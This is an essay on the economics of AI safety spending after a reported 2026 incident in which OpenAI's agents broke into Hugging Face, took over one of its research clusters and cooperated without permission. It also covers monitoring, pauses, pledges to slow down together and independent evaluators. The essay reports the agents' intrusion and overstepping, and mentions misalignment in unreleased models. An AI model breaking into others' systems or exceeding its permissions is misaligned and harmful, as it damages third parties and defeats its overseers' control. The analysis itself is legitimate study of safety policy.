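The delay probably cost more than the investigation. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, and the company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Suppose a company spends $40 billion a year on computing and pauses work that uses a fifth of its chips. Two weeks of those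 chips cost about $300 million, at least 20 times the estimate for the investigation. The actual loss would be smaller if the chips did other useful work, or larger if a rival pulled ahead.

OpenAI also required monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. It estimated that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This is a recurring safety expense, but the percentage is unrelated to the 2023 pledge and doesn't apply to all of the company's chips. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued throughout.

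### Why did OpenAI slow down?

Harm to OpenAI's own systems can't explain the response by itself. The July 4 outage was internal and obvious, yet the company repaired the service and went back to testing within four days. It slowed its research only after it learned that its agents had attacked outsiders. But by then it also knew that the agents had taken over one of its research clusters, a far more serious threat to the company than the outage because agents that could do that might have ruined months of work. Much of what OpenAI did afterward, such as isolating research computers from one another, protects OpenAI at least as much as anyone else.

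Reputation also made the harm to strangers expensive for OpenAI. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expected its handling of the break-in to affect the share price. If investors valued the company at $1 trillion, a 1% fall would cost its owners $10 billion, more than 600 times the highest estimate for the investigation. The studies of share prices found that investors usually care little when a company pollutes its neighbors, but the break-in was also evidence about the product, since customers might worry that the AI agents they use would break into their own systems.

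Hugging Face, the victim, could complain as effectively as Kodak had. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to build defenses against others like it, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Executives elsewhere in the industry also wanted to know more. OpenAI promised a technical report (Fortune, 2026) and published it in August.

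Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, was among those less impressed by the company's openness. He called the first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". In *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he told Straight Arrow that OpenAI seemed to think any publicity was good publicity. An AI that can hack a well-known company does advertise its maker's abilities, but advertising would not require two weeks without training, and the later report included embarrassing details, such as the warnings from May that nobody had acted on.

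OpenAI's staff could also hurt the company by leaving. Its head of ethics and three people who had led safety or alignment work had recently left. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. An AI company depends on skilled researchers roughly as NASA depended on trained astronauts, except that AI researchers can leave because of a danger to other people. A company that loses staff this way may therefore bear part of a harm that would otherwise fall entirely on strangers.

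OpenAI also said it was slowing down because its models had become too capable for its safeguards. Early evidence suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model that took no part in the break-in, might have extremely dangerous hacking abilities. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". By this account, the company might have slowed down even if its agents had never broken into Hugging Face.

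Judging by the dates, the break-in seems to have mattered more at first. OpenAI suspended many of its tests immediately after the incident, and an engineer said publicly on August 5 that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. OpenAI did not formally decide that Astra might be so dangerous until August 7. Astra may have had more effect on how long the slowdown lasted.

Anthropic offers a partial comparison. It had found three incidents of its own, but none became as notorious as the attack on Hugging Face. In mid-August it announced that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, because these would prevent the dangerous behavior. OpenAI announced its pause four days later. OpenAI had the bigger scandal and slowed down more, even though both companies were preparing to sell shares and neither wanted to lose the race. But OpenAI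 may also have had the more dangerous model or the weaker safeguards, so the scandal may not fully explain the difference.

### Spending until the warnings become rare

A company that cares only about profit bases its safety spending mostly on visible failures, because failures that nobody notices cost it little. As AI becomes more capable and visible failures become more common, the company spends more until they are rare enough to tolerate. On this view, OpenAI's safeguards had fallen behind its models, and the Hugging Face break-in led it to raise its spending back to the level that suited its business.

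The accident model shows how this could go wrong. Suppose that without precautions a company would have ten visible incidents a year, each costing it $20 million, and that every $1 million spent on safety prevents about 2% of the remaining incidents. Suppose there is also a hidden danger, which the same spending reduces only a tenth as effectively, and that a more capable generation of AI then doubles both dangers.

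| | Before | After both dangers double |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $69 million | $104 million |
| Visible incidents a year | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hidden danger (100 = the original level without precautions) | 87 | 162 |

The company now spends 50% more on safety and has no more incidents than before, yet the hidden danger has almost doubled. Anyone who judged its safety by its budget or incident record would miss the change. A scandal helps somewhat. If the company learns from it that each incident actually costs $60 million, it will tolerate only a third as many. But it will spend the extra money on preventing the kind of incident that caused the scandal.

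OpenAI's response followed this pattern in part. It began training its agents to stop when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from unknown agents and to stay within their permissions on long tasks, all of which would have helped in July. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitoring using lessons from the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the software would catch something new. OpenAI acknowledged that future incidents might differ and wrote that general techniques remained its priority.

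In 2024 the IAPS count contained no papers on interactions between AI systems or on controlling models that might be misaligned. Two years later, agents that cooperated without permission caused an international scandal, and both subjects also became commercially urgent. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would do more research on control if outsiders showed it was promising. They doubted that incentives to study interacting agents would grow much, and they did not anticipate a failure so easy to trace to one company.

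If visible failures determine how much AI companies spend on safety, charities and governments that fund research to prevent common failures may only be saving the companies money they would have spent anyway. This research could also make executives, voters and officials less worried, because they would see fewer warnings. Research on dangers that produce no warnings avoids both problems. It would still be reckless to welcome more incidents, since nobody can be sure the next one will be small.

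The argument also assumes that companies care only about money. Many people at these companies say they joined to make AI safe, and Anthropic's large investment in interpretability is hard to explain by profit alone. Such people may push safety spending above the level that would maximize profit, though how far depends on how much their employer is willing to lose to rivals.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modeled a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety research, with the largest transfers early on. In the model, the rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the technology is less dangerous, without delaying any new capability. Customers would get less service in the meantime. A company in a race has little reason to adopt the rule alone, because its customers could leave for a rival that offered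 more.

### Promises to slow down together

Employees of the competing companies tried to address this in July 2026 with a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. By July 28 it had 1,134 signatures, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026), including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. Almost a quarter of the signers withheld their names.

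Signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying, but it can still matter if, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's pace depends on how it expects its rival to respond. When hundreds of researchers at rival companies sign the same statement, each company gets some evidence that the others might slow down too, though no proof that they will. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not delaying for a fixed period. That definition is sensible, but it makes a broken promise harder to detect, because each company can decide for itself that it has taken long enough.

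In September, Amodei went further, calling for a global slowdown and pledging that Anthropic would take some steps without waiting for anyone else. According to Talking Points Memo, Altman and Musk said they agreed and seemed willing to join. It also mentioned less flattering explanations, that the companies might have spent too much and want a rest, or might hope to avoid stricter regulation. Ten days later, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported industry insiders saying that it might be impossible to reconcile the race with safety. The White House accord at the end of the month included audits but did not limit the speed of development.

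Anthropic filed the documents for its own share sale on October 26. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of Anthropic's approach, concluded from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also told investors that its plans depended on using AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Because investors can sue over risks a company leaves out, prospectuses tend to dwell on competition, and executives usually word them more carefully than essays.

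In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with four outside organizations in November. These steps could reveal dangers that the companies would otherwise miss or hide, and they cost much less than slowing down. OpenAI had slowed the release of its model Astra in August, but the delay lasted less than four months, and the public could use a version of the model by early December.
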